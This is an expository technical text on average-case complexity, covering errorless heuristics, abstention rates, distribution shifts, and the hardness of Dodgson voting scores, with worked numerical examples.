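A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them. If a coin toss decides whether each pair of vertices in an *n*-vertex graph gets an edge, the largest clique will almost certainly have close to 2 log₂ *n* vertices. An algorithm that always answers "no" when asked whether the graph has a noticeably larger clique is therefore right almost every time, without reading the graph. Faragó (2016), in *Roughly Polynomial Time*, gives two NP-complete examples. The first is whether some clique contains half the vertices, where always answering "no" is right for all but an exponentially small share of graphs. The second is whether a closed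 route along the edges visits every vertex exactly once, where always answering "yes" is equally accurate.

Lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, describe two ranges of clique size for which fast errorless heuristics exist. For cliques slightly smaller than log₂ *n*, the algorithm picks a vertex, keeps only its neighbours, and repeats the process on those that remain. Each step discards about half of the remaining vertices, so the chosen vertices form a clique of about log₂ *n* vertices. The algorithm answers "yes" if this clique is large enough and reports failure otherwise.

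For cliques larger than 10√*n*, an algorithm can use linear algebra to find evidence for a "no". Let *A* be the matrix with 1 for each pair of vertices that has an edge, −1 for each pair that doesn't, and 1s on the diagonal. If the graph has a clique of *k* vertices, let *v* be the vector with 1 for each of them and 0 elsewhere. Then *v*ᵀ*Av* = *k*² and *v*ᵀ*v* = *k*, so the spectral norm of *A*, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is at least *k*. For a random graph, the norm is almost always at most 10√*n*. The algorithm computes the norm, answers "no" if the norm is below *k*, and otherwise reports failure.

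In a graph with 10,000 vertices, answering "no" without examining the graph is almost always right for clique sizes of about 27 or more, but the matrix test only starts to work at about 1,000. For many of the sizes in between, nobody knows a fast errorless heuristic. The same is true for sizes between 1.01 log₂ *n* and 1.99 log₂ *n*, where answering "yes" without examining the graph is almost always right.

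Satisfiability has a similar gap. In a random formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, each clause rules out one in eight assignments. The expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷, so "unsatisfiable" is almost certainly the right answer. The best fast errorless heuristic needs about *n*^1.5 clauses for *n* variables, or roughly 32,000 here. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that most formulas with at least about *n*^1.4 clauses have a short certificate of unsatisfiability, but nobody knows how to find it quickly.

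### Average polynomial time

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s and based it on running time rather than failure. The algorithms in his theory always answer correctly but may be slow on rare inputs.

Polynomial average running time, the obvious criterion, is fragile because it can depend on the kind of machine used. Bogdanov and Trevisan consider an algorithm that takes about *n*² steps on most inputs of length *n*, and 2^(*n*/2) steps on the remaining 2^(*n*/2) inputs. The slow inputs make up a fraction 2^(−*n*/2) of the total, so they add only one step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, each slow input takes 2ⁿ steps, and together they add 2^(*n*/2) steps to the average, or about 10¹⁵ steps when *n* = 100.

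Levin's definition avoids this by requiring that slower runs be rarer. In one of its equivalent forms, an algorithm runs in average polynomial time if there are a polynomial *p* and a constant ε > 0 such that, for every *n* and every *T*,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_n}[\text{running time on } x \ge T]\le \frac{p(n)}{T^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Squaring every running time merely halves ε.

An errorless heuristic scheme is an errorless heuristic that takes a failure allowance δ along with the input, fails with probability at most δ, and runs in time polynomial in *n*/δ. Impagliazzo introduced the idea as a "benign algorithm scheme" in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* and proved that a problem has one exactly when some algorithm solves it in average polynomial time.

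One can turn an average-polynomial-time algorithm into a scheme by running it with a time limit and reporting failure if it has not finished. A limit of *T* = (*p*(*n*)/δ)^(1/ε) makes the right-hand side of the inequality exactly δ. If *p*(*n*) = *n* and ε = 1/2, then for inputs of length 100 and an allowance of δ = 1%, the limit is (100/0.01)², or 100 million steps. Cutting the allowance to 0.1% raises the limit to 10 billion steps.

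To go the other way, one runs the scheme with a failure allowance of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until it gives an answer. It must eventually answer, because once the allowance is smaller than the input's probability, failing on that input alone would exceed the allowance. After *k* rounds, which take time polynomial in 2ᵏ*n*, at most one in 2ᵏ inputs remains unanswered. Long runs are therefore rare enough to meet Levin's definition. The method needs the failure symbol, because one could not tell when to stop if the scheme returned wrong answers instead.

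### From average time to a flag

Erdélyi and colleagues proved that every problem in average polynomial time under the uniform distribution has a frequently self-knowingly correct polynomial-time algorithm. On an input of length *n*, their algorithm runs a benign scheme with a failure allowance of δ = 1/(*n* + 1)³. It flags any answer from the scheme "definitely", and if the scheme fails, it outputs an arbitrary answer flagged "maybe". The "definitely" flag is sound because the scheme never gives a wrong answer, and the running time is polynomial because 1/δ is (*n* + 1)³.

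The cube in 1/(*n* + 1)³ is there because Impagliazzo's failure allowance covers all inputs of length up to *n* together, whereas "frequently" concerns inputs of length exactly *n*. The standard uniform distribution over strings of all lengths gives length *i* a total probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Lengths 1 to *n* together have probability *n*/(*n* + 1), and length *n* alone has 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is 1/*n*² of that total. In the worst case, all the failures occur at length *n*, and the failure rate there is *n*² times the allowance. With an allowance of 1/(*n* + 1)³, that rate is at most *n*²/(*n* + 1)³, which is less than 1/*n* and so tends to zero.

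At *n* = 100, the allowance is about one in a million, and at most about 1% of the strings of length 100 get a "maybe". An allowance of 1/(*n* + 1)² would be too large, because the scheme could then fail on 98% of these strings.

No such correction is needed if each input size has its own distribution, as in Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey. An allowance of 1/*n* then gives an abstention rate of at most 1/*n*, whatever the distribution. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* gives a matching definition, in which the total probability of the "maybe" inputs of length *n* must tend to zero under a stated distribution. The definition also requires the scheme to be correct on inputs with probability zero.

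The converse of the theorem is false, because the halting problem coded in strings of zeros has a frequently self-knowingly correct algorithm but no average-polynomial-time algorithm. An average-polynomial-time algorithm would have to give the right answer on every string with positive probability, including the strings of zeros, and would therefore decide the halting problem. Decidable problems can also be counterexamples. A string of *n* zeros has probability 2⁻ⁿ among strings of its length, so Levin's inequality allows at most exponential running time on it. Any problem about strings of zeros that requires doubly exponential time is therefore outside average polynomial time.

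A scheme lets the user lower the abstention rate on a given input size by allowing more running time. GreedyWinner has no such option, and Erdélyi and colleagues saw no obvious way to get an average-polynomial-time result from it.

### Undecidable problems with nearly full coverage

In generic-case complexity, an algorithm must never give a wrong answer, but it may run forever on a share of inputs that approaches zero as input size grows. Ilya Kapovich, Alexei Myasnikov, Paul Schupp and Vladimir Shpilrain introduced the subject in 2003 for problems about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry.

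One such problem, the word problem, is to decide whether a given product of a group's generators equals the identity. For some groups, no algorithm can decide this for every product. Some of these groups have a generator *t* that appears exactly as often as its inverse in each defining equation, when the equation is written as a product equal to the identity. Applying the equations then never changes the number of *t*s minus the number of their inverses, so a product with a nonzero difference cannot equal the identity. A fast algorithm can compute the difference and answer "definitely not" whenever it isn't zero. In a random product of length *n*, the difference behaves like a random walk, and the probability that it is zero shrinks like 1/√*n*. Coverage therefore tends to 100% as *n* grows, even though the problem is undecidable.

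Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Myasnikov proved in 2006 that the halting problem can be easy in this sense. They considered Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer, with a tape that has a left end. As the number of internal states grows, nearly every program runs off that end before it repeats a state. A short simulation detects this and shows that the program never reaches its halting state. Every input here is a genuine program, unlike in the example with strings of zeros, but the high coverage still comes from programs that crash almost at once, and the proof relies on the tape having an end.

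An algorithm that may run forever leaves its user unsure how long to wait. Effective dense computability, a notion due to Eric Astor, Denis Hirschfeldt and Carl Jockusch, avoids this by requiring the algorithm to stop on every input with either the right answer or "don't know". The share of "don't know" answers must also tend to zero. This is very close to Homan and Hemaspaandra's definition, except that it measures the share among the first *N* numbers instead of among strings of one length.

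### Turning error-prone heuristics into errorless ones

If running time doesn't matter, some problems provably have a good error-prone algorithm but no good errorless one. In 1944 Emil Post constructed what he called simple sets of numbers. A program can list the members of a simple set, and infinitely many numbers lie outside it, but no program can list infinitely many nonmembers without including a member by mistake. A simple set can be so sparse that its share of the numbers up to *N* tends to zero, so an algorithm that always answers "not a member" is right for almost all numbers. An errorless algorithm with coverage tending to 100% would have to answer "definitely not a member" for infinitely many numbers. Running it on 1, 2, 3 and so on would therefore list infinitely many nonmembers without a mistake, which no program can do.

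For fast algorithms and problems in NP, the question is open. Impagliazzo raised it in his 1995 survey, and Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, connected it to an older question about instance checkers. An instance checker is a fast randomised program that solves a problem by querying another program, which may be faulty. If the other program is always right, the checker answers correctly with probability at least 3/4. If the other program is faulty in any way, the checker gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/4, and otherwise answers correctly or reports failure. Repeating the procedure makes the probability of a wrong answer tiny.

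A checker can make an error-prone heuristic errorless, except with a tiny probability. Suppose the checker queries the heuristic 100 times, and the heuristic gets one in a million queries of that kind wrong. By the union bound, all 100 answers are right with probability at least 99.99%, and the checker can then output an answer. If some of them are wrong, the checker will almost always either report failure or still output a correct answer.

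Nobody knows whether NP-complete problems have instance checkers. Hirahara and Santhanam proved that weaker checkers, which may fail on rare inputs, would be enough to solve NP-complete problems errorlessly with the help of error-prone heuristics. They also proved a form of the converse, that any general method for doing this would yield such checkers. Both results concern methods in which all questions are fixed before any answers are received, and which may use some extra information for each input length.

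They also found cases in which the conversion works without any unproved assumption. One is the class of problems in which every input, whether the answer is "yes" or "no", has exactly one valid certificate. If fast error-prone heuristics exist for all such problems, so do fast errorless ones, because, as with satisfiability, one can check each certificate a heuristic finds and discard the wrong ones. This approach does not work for NP in general, where a "no" need not have a short certificate.

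*Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2022) constructs a hypothetical world in which every algorithm can consult a certain black box. In that world, all NP problems have good error-prone heuristics, but some have no good errorless ones. Many standard proof techniques work equally well whatever black box the algorithms can consult, so these techniques cannot prove that good error-prone heuristics for all NP problems imply good errorless ones.

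An equivalence between errorless and error-prone hardness could have large consequences for cryptography. Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, studied the problem of deciding whether a string has a short description, where the measure of length also includes the time needed to reconstruct the string. They proved that this problem is hard for errorless heuristics exactly when some problem solvable in exponential time has no fast randomised algorithm, a condition most theorists believe holds. They also proved that it is hard for error-prone heuristics exactly when a form of one-way function exists. Cryptography depends on such functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If errorless hardness implied error-prone hardness for this problem, the existence of these functions would follow from a much weaker assumption.

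### How few "maybe" answers are possible

There is strong evidence that a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem cannot make the number of "maybe" answers very small. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects results on how many inputs of each length a polynomial-time algorithm can get wrong. These results also limit "maybe" answers, because changing every "maybe" to "no" produces at most one error for each "maybe" replaced.

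| "Don't know" inputs of length *n* | Consequence, if the problem is NP-hard |
|---|---|
| Polynomially many, such as *n*³ | P = NP |
| Quasi-polynomially many, such as *n*^(log *n*) | Quasi-polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP |
| Subexponentially many, meaning at most 2^(*n*^ε) for every ε > 0 and large enough *n* | Collapse of the polynomial hierarchy |

The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes built on NP. Most theorists expect all its levels to be different, and a collapse would make them all the same from some level up. The polynomial limit follows from work by Ogiwara and Watanabe in 1991. The quasi-polynomial limit comes from Homer and Longpré and from Buhrman and Homer. Buhrman and Hitchcock proved the subexponential limit in 2008.

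For algorithms that abstain, the polynomial limit has a short proof from an older theorem. Stephen Mahaney proved in 1982 that P = NP if any NP-hard problem has only polynomially many "yes" inputs of each length. Suppose a fast self-knowingly correct algorithm for an NP-hard problem outputs "maybe" on only polynomially many inputs of each length. Define a new problem whose "yes" inputs are those where the algorithm outputs "maybe" and the right answer is "yes". If there are no such inputs, the algorithm solves the original problem, because the right answer is "no" whenever it outputs "maybe".

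Otherwise, any input of the original problem can be translated into an input of the new one. The translation leaves inputs flagged "maybe" unchanged and replaces each input flagged "definitely" with a fixed "yes" or "no" input of the new problem that has the same answer. The new problem is therefore NP-hard too, and since it has few "yes" inputs, Mahaney's theorem implies P = NP. This translation doesn't work for an error-prone algorithm, which doesn't indicate which inputs to leave unchanged.

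These limits apply to the number of "maybe" inputs, which can be enormous even when they are a tiny share of all strings. There are about 10^301,030 possible strings of a million bits (125 kilobytes).

| Number of "maybe" inputs | Value at *n* = 1,000,000 | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 10^18 | 10^−301,012 |
| *n*^(log₂ *n*) | about 10^120 | about 10^−300,910 |
| 2^(√*n*) | about 10^301 | about 10^−300,729 |
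| 2ⁿ/*n*² | about 10^301,018 | 10^−12 |

For inputs one million bits long, an algorithm with an abstention rate of 1/*n*² answers "maybe" on only one input in a trillion, but that is still about 10^301,018 inputs. Even 2^(√*n*) abstentions are too many for the subexponential limit to apply. An algorithm can therefore cover very nearly 100% of inputs to an NP-hard problem without contradicting any of these results. GreedyWinner is an example. With five candidates and 2,000 voters, there are about 10^4,158 possible elections, so its bound of 0.0018 allows a "maybe" on more than 10^4,155 of them.

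The subexponential limit is also close to the best possible. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that, for every *k*, padding the inputs gives an NP-complete problem that a fast algorithm can solve with errors on at most 2^(*n*^(1/*k*)) inputs of length *n*.

### Limits on the share of "maybe" answers

No one has shown that P ≠ NP makes an abstention rate such as 1/*n*² impossible for some NP problem. According to the University of Ottawa notes, one of the central open problems is whether P ≠ NP implies that some NP problem has no fast errorless heuristic under a suitable distribution.

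The best result in this direction is Shuichi Hirahara's 2021 proof that if all problems in the polynomial hierarchy have fast randomised errorless schemes, under every distribution that a fast program can sample from, then all of them have algorithms that take at most 2^(O(*n*/log *n*)) steps on every input. This improves on the 2ⁿ steps of exhaustive search but is still far from polynomial. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that the bound can be lowered to polynomial time if and only if a fast algorithm for coarsely estimating how far a string can be compressed, given a limit on decompression time, implies a fast algorithm for a finer estimate. They also proved that no argument that works with every black box can prove this implication.

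Stronger assumptions give much tighter limits. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a theorem by Ryan O'Donnell about fast algorithms, meaning those that a small circuit can carry out for each input length *n*. If there is an NP problem on which every fast algorithm errs on at least 1/*p*(*n*) of inputs, for some fixed polynomial *p*, then there is another on which every fast algorithm errs on at least 1/2 − 1/*n*^0.33 of inputs.

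This also limits coverage. Suppose a self-knowingly correct algorithm for that second problem has abstention rate *a*. Changing all its "maybe" answers to "yes", or all to "no", whichever is right more often, gives an algorithm that errs on at most *a*/2 of inputs. So *a* must be at least 1 − 2/*n*^0.33, and coverage can be at most 2/*n*^0.33. If the theorem already applies at *n* = 1,000,000, the limit on coverage there is about 2%.

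*New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions* (2024) derives a similar limit for functions with longer outputs than "yes" or "no", assuming that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. For every α > 0, it uses an NP-complete problem to construct a function that no such algorithm can compute correctly on more than 1/*n*^α of inputs. Any fast self-knowingly correct algorithm for that function must therefore flag nearly all its answers "maybe".

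## How the guarantee depends on the input distribution

The bounds on how often GreedyWinner answers "maybe" all assume uniformly random ballots. Few electorates vote like that, so it matters how much of the guarantee holds under other distributions.

Soundness holds under any input distribution because it applies to every input. A distribution shift changes only how often each input occurs, so it can lower the share of answers flagged as reliable but can't make a flagged answer wrong.

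Users can also easily see the loss of coverage without knowing any of the right answers. If an algorithm normally answers "maybe" on 0.18% of inputs, or about two in 1,000, and then does so on 30 of the next 1,000, the inputs must have changed. A confidence threshold tuned on past questions doesn't provide this warning, because a shift can make its flagged answers less accurate without changing how often it abstains.

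A sound flag can still mark wrong answers as reliable if the correct answers change, for example because of a new rule for ties. An errorless heuristic can also start to make errors after the input distribution shifts, if the new inputs had probability zero under the original distribution.

### Two bounds on the new "maybe" rate

Let *M* be the set of inputs on which an algorithm answers "maybe", and let δ be the probability of *M* under the old distribution *D*. Suppose that under the new distribution *D*′ no input is more than *K* times as likely as before. Then

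$$D'(M)=\sum_{x\in M}D'(x)\le K\sum_{x\in M}D(x)=K\delta.$$

Bogdanov and Trevisan use this inequality, with *K* polynomial in the input size, to show when a translation from one problem to another preserves average-case ease.

The other bound uses the total variation distance *d* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one set of inputs. *M* is a set of inputs, so its probability under the new distribution is at most δ + *d*.

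The two bounds suit different kinds of shift. For five candidates and 2,000 voters, the bound δ is 0.18%. If no election becomes more than ten times more likely, the new "maybe" rate is at most 1.8%. The distance *d* could then be as large as 90%, which would make the additive bound nearly useless. If instead 95% of the elections come from the old source and 5% from a new one that the user knows nothing about, some elections may have become billions of times more likely, so *K* gives no useful limit. But *d* is at most 5%, so the "maybe" rate is at most 5.18%. Without more information about *M*, neither bound can be improved, because the shift might raise the probability of exactly the inputs in *M*.

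An adversary can raise the "maybe" rate to 100% by sending only inputs from *M*. Both bounds allow for this, since it makes some input at least 1/δ = 556 times more likely and moves the distribution by at least 99.82%. Such inputs are easy to write for GreedyWinner. Most voters just need to rank the same candidate first and the same other candidate last, with at least one candidate in between. If a slow exact method handles the "maybe" cases, it would have to process about 18 of 10,000 ordinary elections, but all 10,000 if an adversary chose them.

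The factor *K* grows quickly when an input has many independent parts. If each of 2,000 voters is up to 1% more likely to cast a given ballot than under the uniform distribution, a whole election can become 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million, times more likely. This does no harm here because, with five candidates, the sharper bound from the worked example, (*m*² − *m*)e^(−2*n*/*m*²), is only about 10⁻⁶⁸, and the product of the two is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. For five candidates, the product tends to zero as the number of voters grows, provided that no ballot is more than about 8.3% more likely than under the uniform distribution. Real preferences depart from uniformity by much more than that and need a separate analysis.

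### Electorates with common opinions

The standard alternative to uniformly random ballots is the Impartial Anonymous Culture, which makes every possible tally (the number of voters who cast each ranking) equally likely. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* illustrates the difference with two candidates and billions of voters. Under uniformly random ballots, each candidate almost certainly gets close to 50% of the vote, whereas under equally likely tallies a 50% share is no more probable than any other.

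Under this model one ranking can dominate, so GreedyWinner's coverage no longer tends to 100%. With three candidates, a rival fails GreedyScore's test only if at least half of the voters cast one particular ranking, with the rival first and the scored candidate last. In a large electorate, each of the six possible rankings has a (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, chance of reaching that share, so GreedyWinner returns "maybe" in 6/32 of elections. A similar calculation gives upper limits for four and five candidates.

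| Candidates | Share of "maybe" elections as the number of voters grows |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18.75% |
| 4 | at most 6.4% |
| 5 | below 0.01% |

GreedyWinner is therefore not frequently self-knowingly correct over this distribution, as *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* concludes, but the practical effect depends on the number of candidates. With five candidates, GreedyWinner does not guarantee its answer in fewer than one election in 10,000. With three, the figure is nearly one in five, but in all of those elections a majority of voters cast the same ballot, so their favourite is a Condorcet winner, which a simple extra check would find.

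Harder cases exist with more candidates. One of the examples in *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity*, scaled to 1,800 voters, has 700 ballots (*e*, *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*), 600 ballots (*e*, *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*) and 500 ballots (*d*, *a*, *e*, *c*, *b*), again from least to most preferred. DodgsonQuick gives *a* a score of 200 and *c* a score of 300, so it elects *a*. But *a* needs 201 more votes against *c*, and each takes two swaps because there is always another candidate between them. The true scores are 402 for *a* and 301 for *c*, so *c* should win. GreedyWinner also picks *a* but flags its answer "maybe", since 1,100 of the 1,800 voters rank *c* above *a* with another candidate in between. All of this still holds if the three shares change slightly, so elections like this one keep a positive probability however large the electorate grows, and DodgsonQuick gives a wrong answer without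 warning in all of them.

The same paper proposes an algorithm whose coverage depends much less on how people vote. It computes a relaxed score that allows swaps on fractions of a ballot, making the problem a linear program solvable in polynomial time. The relaxed score never exceeds the true one and falls short of it by less than (*m* − 1)! (*m* − 1)*e*, where *e* is the constant 2.718…. For five candidates, this bound is 261 swaps. If the leader is ahead by at least that much, the algorithm can flag the winner "definitely". A lead of 277 would also cover Dodgson's own treatment of ties. A lead this small would be extraordinary in a national election. Even in the close US presidential election of 2000, the two leading candidates were more than half a million votes apart.

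### An adversary who chooses how people vote

Xia and Zheng (2022), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, study a model in which an adversary has some control over the electorate. They point out that many researchers have criticised uniform ballots as unrealistic, along with every other model in which all voters draw independently from one distribution. The adversary picks a distribution for each voter from a permitted set, and each voter then draws a ballot independently. If the set contains only the uniform distribution, this is the model that Homan and Hemaspaandra used. As the set grows, the model approaches the worst case.

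The task is to decide whether a candidate's Dodgson score is at most a given number. An algorithm may report failure with probability at most 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of candidates, but every "yes" or "no" must be correct. It must meet this standard whichever distributions the adversary picks from the set, so the definition requires a sound flag and high coverage across a family of distributions.

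Xia and Zheng's easy case relaxes uniform voting with a parameter α between 0 and 1. The adversary chooses a ranking for each voter, who casts it with probability 1 − α and otherwise casts a uniformly random ranking. Xia and Zheng proved that the task stays easy for any α from 1 − 1/*m* to 1, provided there are enough voters. With five candidates and α = 0.8, a voter casts the adversary's ranking with a probability of about 20.7%, almost 25 times the 0.83% under uniform voting. The probability of a whole election can be multiplied by almost 25 for each voter, which makes the bound *K*δ useless, so they had to analyse the ballots directly.

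Their algorithm runs GreedyScore, compares a score flagged "definitely" with the given number, and reports failure on a "maybe". The probability of failure is at most

$$2(m-1)\,e^{-n/(72m^2)}.$$

The corresponding bound for uniform ballots has 8 in place of 72, so getting the same bound takes nine times as many voters when the adversary has influence. With five candidates, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% takes 12,033 voters instead of 1,337.

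These figures are pessimistic for the same reason as before. At α = 0.8 with five candidates, the probability that a voter ranks a given rival above the candidate, with at least one other candidate between them, is at most 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44, whatever ranking the adversary picks. A "maybe" requires at least half the voters to do this for the same rival. By the Chernoff bound, the probability of that is at most 4e^(−0.0072*n*), which is below 1% with 833 or more voters.

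This calculation also shows that the probability stays below one half as long as α is greater than *m*/(*m* + 2), which is 5/7 for five candidates. If α is lower, the adversary can give every voter the same favourite ranking, with one candidate first and another last. With enough voters, GreedyScore will then almost always answer "maybe" for the candidate in last place. A modest change in how much the voters agree can therefore reduce the coverage for that candidate from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

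Some voting rules remain hard to compute even when the ballot distribution is only slightly different from uniform. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs of candidates. Xia and Zheng proved that deciding whether some candidate's Kemeny score is below a given limit remains hard at α = 1 − 1/*m*, and even at 1 − 1/*m*^*d* for any constant *d*, unless NP = ZPP. ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial expected time, and most theorists believe that it is smaller than NP. By contrast, Dodgson scores are easy to compute at α = 1 − 1/*m*, although both problems are NP-hard in the worst case.

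### Hard elections with predictable favourites

Dodgson scores become hard to compute when voters' top choices are fixed and the rest of their rankings are random. Xia and Zheng were thinking of recommender systems, which may have so many alternatives that they can reliably learn only each user's favourites. In the simplest version of the model, the adversary gives each voter a ranking, and then all the candidates below the top *K* places are shuffled randomly. Here *K* is a number of candidates, and it might be the square root of *m*.

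The proof uses the favourites to encode an NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether some of a given collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had shown how to turn this problem into an election in which one candidate's Dodgson score reveals the answer. Suppose that election has 100 candidates. The adversary adds 9,900 dummy candidates at the bottom of every ballot, for a total of 10,000. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the favourites are the original candidates and the shuffling affects only the dummies. No original candidate ever needs to pass a dummy, so the score is unchanged, and an algorithm that could compute it would solve the NP-complete problem.

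A voter's complete ranking is extremely unpredictable in this example, because each possible ranking has a probability of only 1 in 9,900 factorial. But all the randomness is in a part of the ballot that doesn't affect the score. A distribution can therefore look very spread out and still put all its weight on hard inputs.

Xia and Zheng's general theorem allows some noise at the top as well. It requires a distribution that reproduces a chosen top-*K* ranking with probability at least 1 − 1/*K*, and an adversary who can rename the candidates freely. For a puzzle election with *m*₁ candidates and *n* voters, the proof adds enough dummy candidates to make *K* equal to 2*m*₁*n*. Each voter's top-*K* ranking then differs from the one chosen for that voter with probability at most 1/(2*m*₁*n*), so by the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one voter is at most 1/(2*m*₁).

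The proof relies on the rule against wrong answers. To solve a puzzle, one draws a random election from the adversary's distributions. If some voter has departed from the plan, one answers "yes" by default. Otherwise one runs the supposed fast algorithm and answers "no" only if it outputs "no". This "no" is always right, because the algorithm may fail but is never wrong. An unsolvable puzzle gets a "no" with at least a constant probability, and repetition brings that probability close to 1. If every NP problem had a fast randomised method of this kind, NP would equal ZPP. Xia and Zheng add that the result holds even if the required probability of success shrinks towards zero, so allowing more "maybe" answers doesn't help.

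Similar results hold for Young's rule, which elects the candidate who becomes a Condorcet winner after removing the fewest voters, and for two rules that elect committees. All these theorems concern the worst choice of favourites within a family. Real voters do have firm favourites, but nothing suggests that those favourites encode covering problems. The theorems rule out a coverage guarantee that holds for every electorate of this type, but they leave open what coverage is possible for a particular electorate.

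### High coverage on worthless questions

A favourable distribution can also make a coverage figure meaningless. The simplest way to produce such a distribution is to pad the inputs, as in the earlier example where *k* zeros follow every real instance of length *k*. Hemaspaandra and Williams warn that error frequencies can change sharply under translations that complexity theorists otherwise regard as harmless.

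A low "maybe" rate under the uniform distribution does not guarantee a low rate on the inputs users send. Under the uniform distribution on strings of length 2*k*, the "maybe" rate δ is 2⁻ᵏ. If users send only real instances, each of these becomes *K* = 2ᵏ times likelier, so the bound *K*δ on the new rate is 1. The true rate is also 1, since the algorithm answers "maybe" on every real instance.

Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes a less artificial-looking version, a programming language called SpaciousC++. A program runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise stops at once. Programmers can still run any C++ program by putting enough spaces in front of it. Yet a tester that only counts spaces can correctly report, for almost every program, that it halts. Valmari calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing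 the result".

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein tried to guard against convenient distributions by describing deliberately hard ones, which they called juntas. They hoped that a problem that was easy under a junta would be easy under any reasonable distribution. Their three basic conditions are as follows:

- **Hardness:** the problem is still NP-hard when restricted to inputs with positive probability.
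- **Balance:** at every large enough length, "yes" and "no" instances each have at least some fixed share of the probability.
- **Dichotomy:** the probability of an input of length *n* is either zero or at least 2^(−*p*(*n*)), for some polynomial *p*.

The balance condition excludes simple padding, where almost every answer is "no". But Erdélyi and colleagues found a distribution that meets all three conditions and still makes satisfiability very easy. At each length *n*, it splits almost all of the probability evenly between one obviously satisfiable formula and one obviously unsatisfiable formula. Every other string has a probability of 2^(−*n*²). An algorithm that recognises the two special formulas and answers "yes" to everything else is wrong with probability at most 2^(−(*n*² − *n*)). At *n* = 100, that is less than 10⁻²⁹⁸⁰.

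The algorithm can easily be given a sound flag by having it answer "maybe" on everything except the two special formulas. It then has almost perfect coverage under the contrived distribution, but under the uniform distribution it answers "maybe" on all but two of the 2ⁿ strings.

Procaccia and Rosenschein had added two further conditions for the voting problems they were studying, and presented the general approach as a hope. Erdélyi and colleagues therefore treat their example as a reason to strengthen the basic conditions. They suggest replacing dichotomy with "almost-uniformity", under which the probabilities of any two possible inputs of the same length differ by at most a constant factor. This excludes their satisfiability example, but not another construction in the same paper. In that construction, every string that begins with 00 is a "yes" instance, and a real question *x* appears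 only as 1*x* followed by |*x*|² + 2 ones, where |*x*| is the length of *x*. The uniform distribution satisfies almost-uniformity, and it is balanced for this problem because a quarter of all strings begin with 00. Real questions are still a vanishing share of the inputs. Erdélyi and colleagues doubt that any simple, general conditions would achieve the original aim.

### Programs that fall off the tape

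The earlier result that nearly every program runs off the end of a one-way tape comes from *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013). The paper proves it for a common textbook model, not for an input format designed to produce it, and the proof shows where the high coverage comes from.

Half of all programs crash on their first step, because the machine starts at the left end of its tape and half of all first instructions move it left. As long as a program keeps entering new states, each move is equally likely to go left or right across the set of all programs, so its position behaves like a random walk. A theorem of George Pólya implies that such a walk falls off the left end with probability 1. As the number of states grows, a typical program runs longer before repeating one, so the share of programs that crash before a repetition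 tends to 100%.

This convergence is slow. A program with *n* states typically repeats a state after roughly √*n* steps, and a random walk survives *k* steps with a probability of about 0.8/√*k*. Together, these estimates give an undecided share of about 0.8/*n*^(1/4), which is 15% for 1,000 states and still 2.6% for a million.

The argument fails on a tape that extends in both directions, which Hamkins and Miasnikov call unsatisfactory. For this two-way tape, they could show only that a tester can settle the programs with no instruction that leads to the halting state, about 13.5% of all programs (1/*e*², in the limit). Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen wrote in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) that it was still unknown whether a tester could settle almost all programs on a two-way tape.

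In some languages, a halting tester that never errs cannot bring its share of "I don't know" answers down toward zero. Valmari considers languages in which a program can end with a block of arbitrary data and read that data as it runs. The tester must decide whether a program halts when given its own text as input. For every such language there is a constant *c* > 0, depending only on the language, such that any tester that never errs must answer "I don't know" on at least a share *c* of all programs up to length *n*, once *n* is large enough. The halting problem is undecidable in all these models, but the best possible coverage differs between them.

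### A distribution that exposes every weakness

An algorithm that answers "maybe" on even one input cannot guarantee a "maybe" rate below 100% under every distribution, because its rate is 100% under the distribution that always produces that input. Such a guarantee would require an algorithm that never answers "maybe", and a polynomial-time algorithm could meet it for an NP-hard problem only if P = NP.

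A single distribution can be almost as demanding. Levin first proved this, and Bogdanov and Trevisan present a later proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The later proof uses the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the smallest combined length in bits of a program and input that produce the string. The universal distribution gives a string of complexity *c* a probability proportional to 2⁻ᶜ. A string of a million zeros has a short description, so it is far more probable than a typical string of that length.

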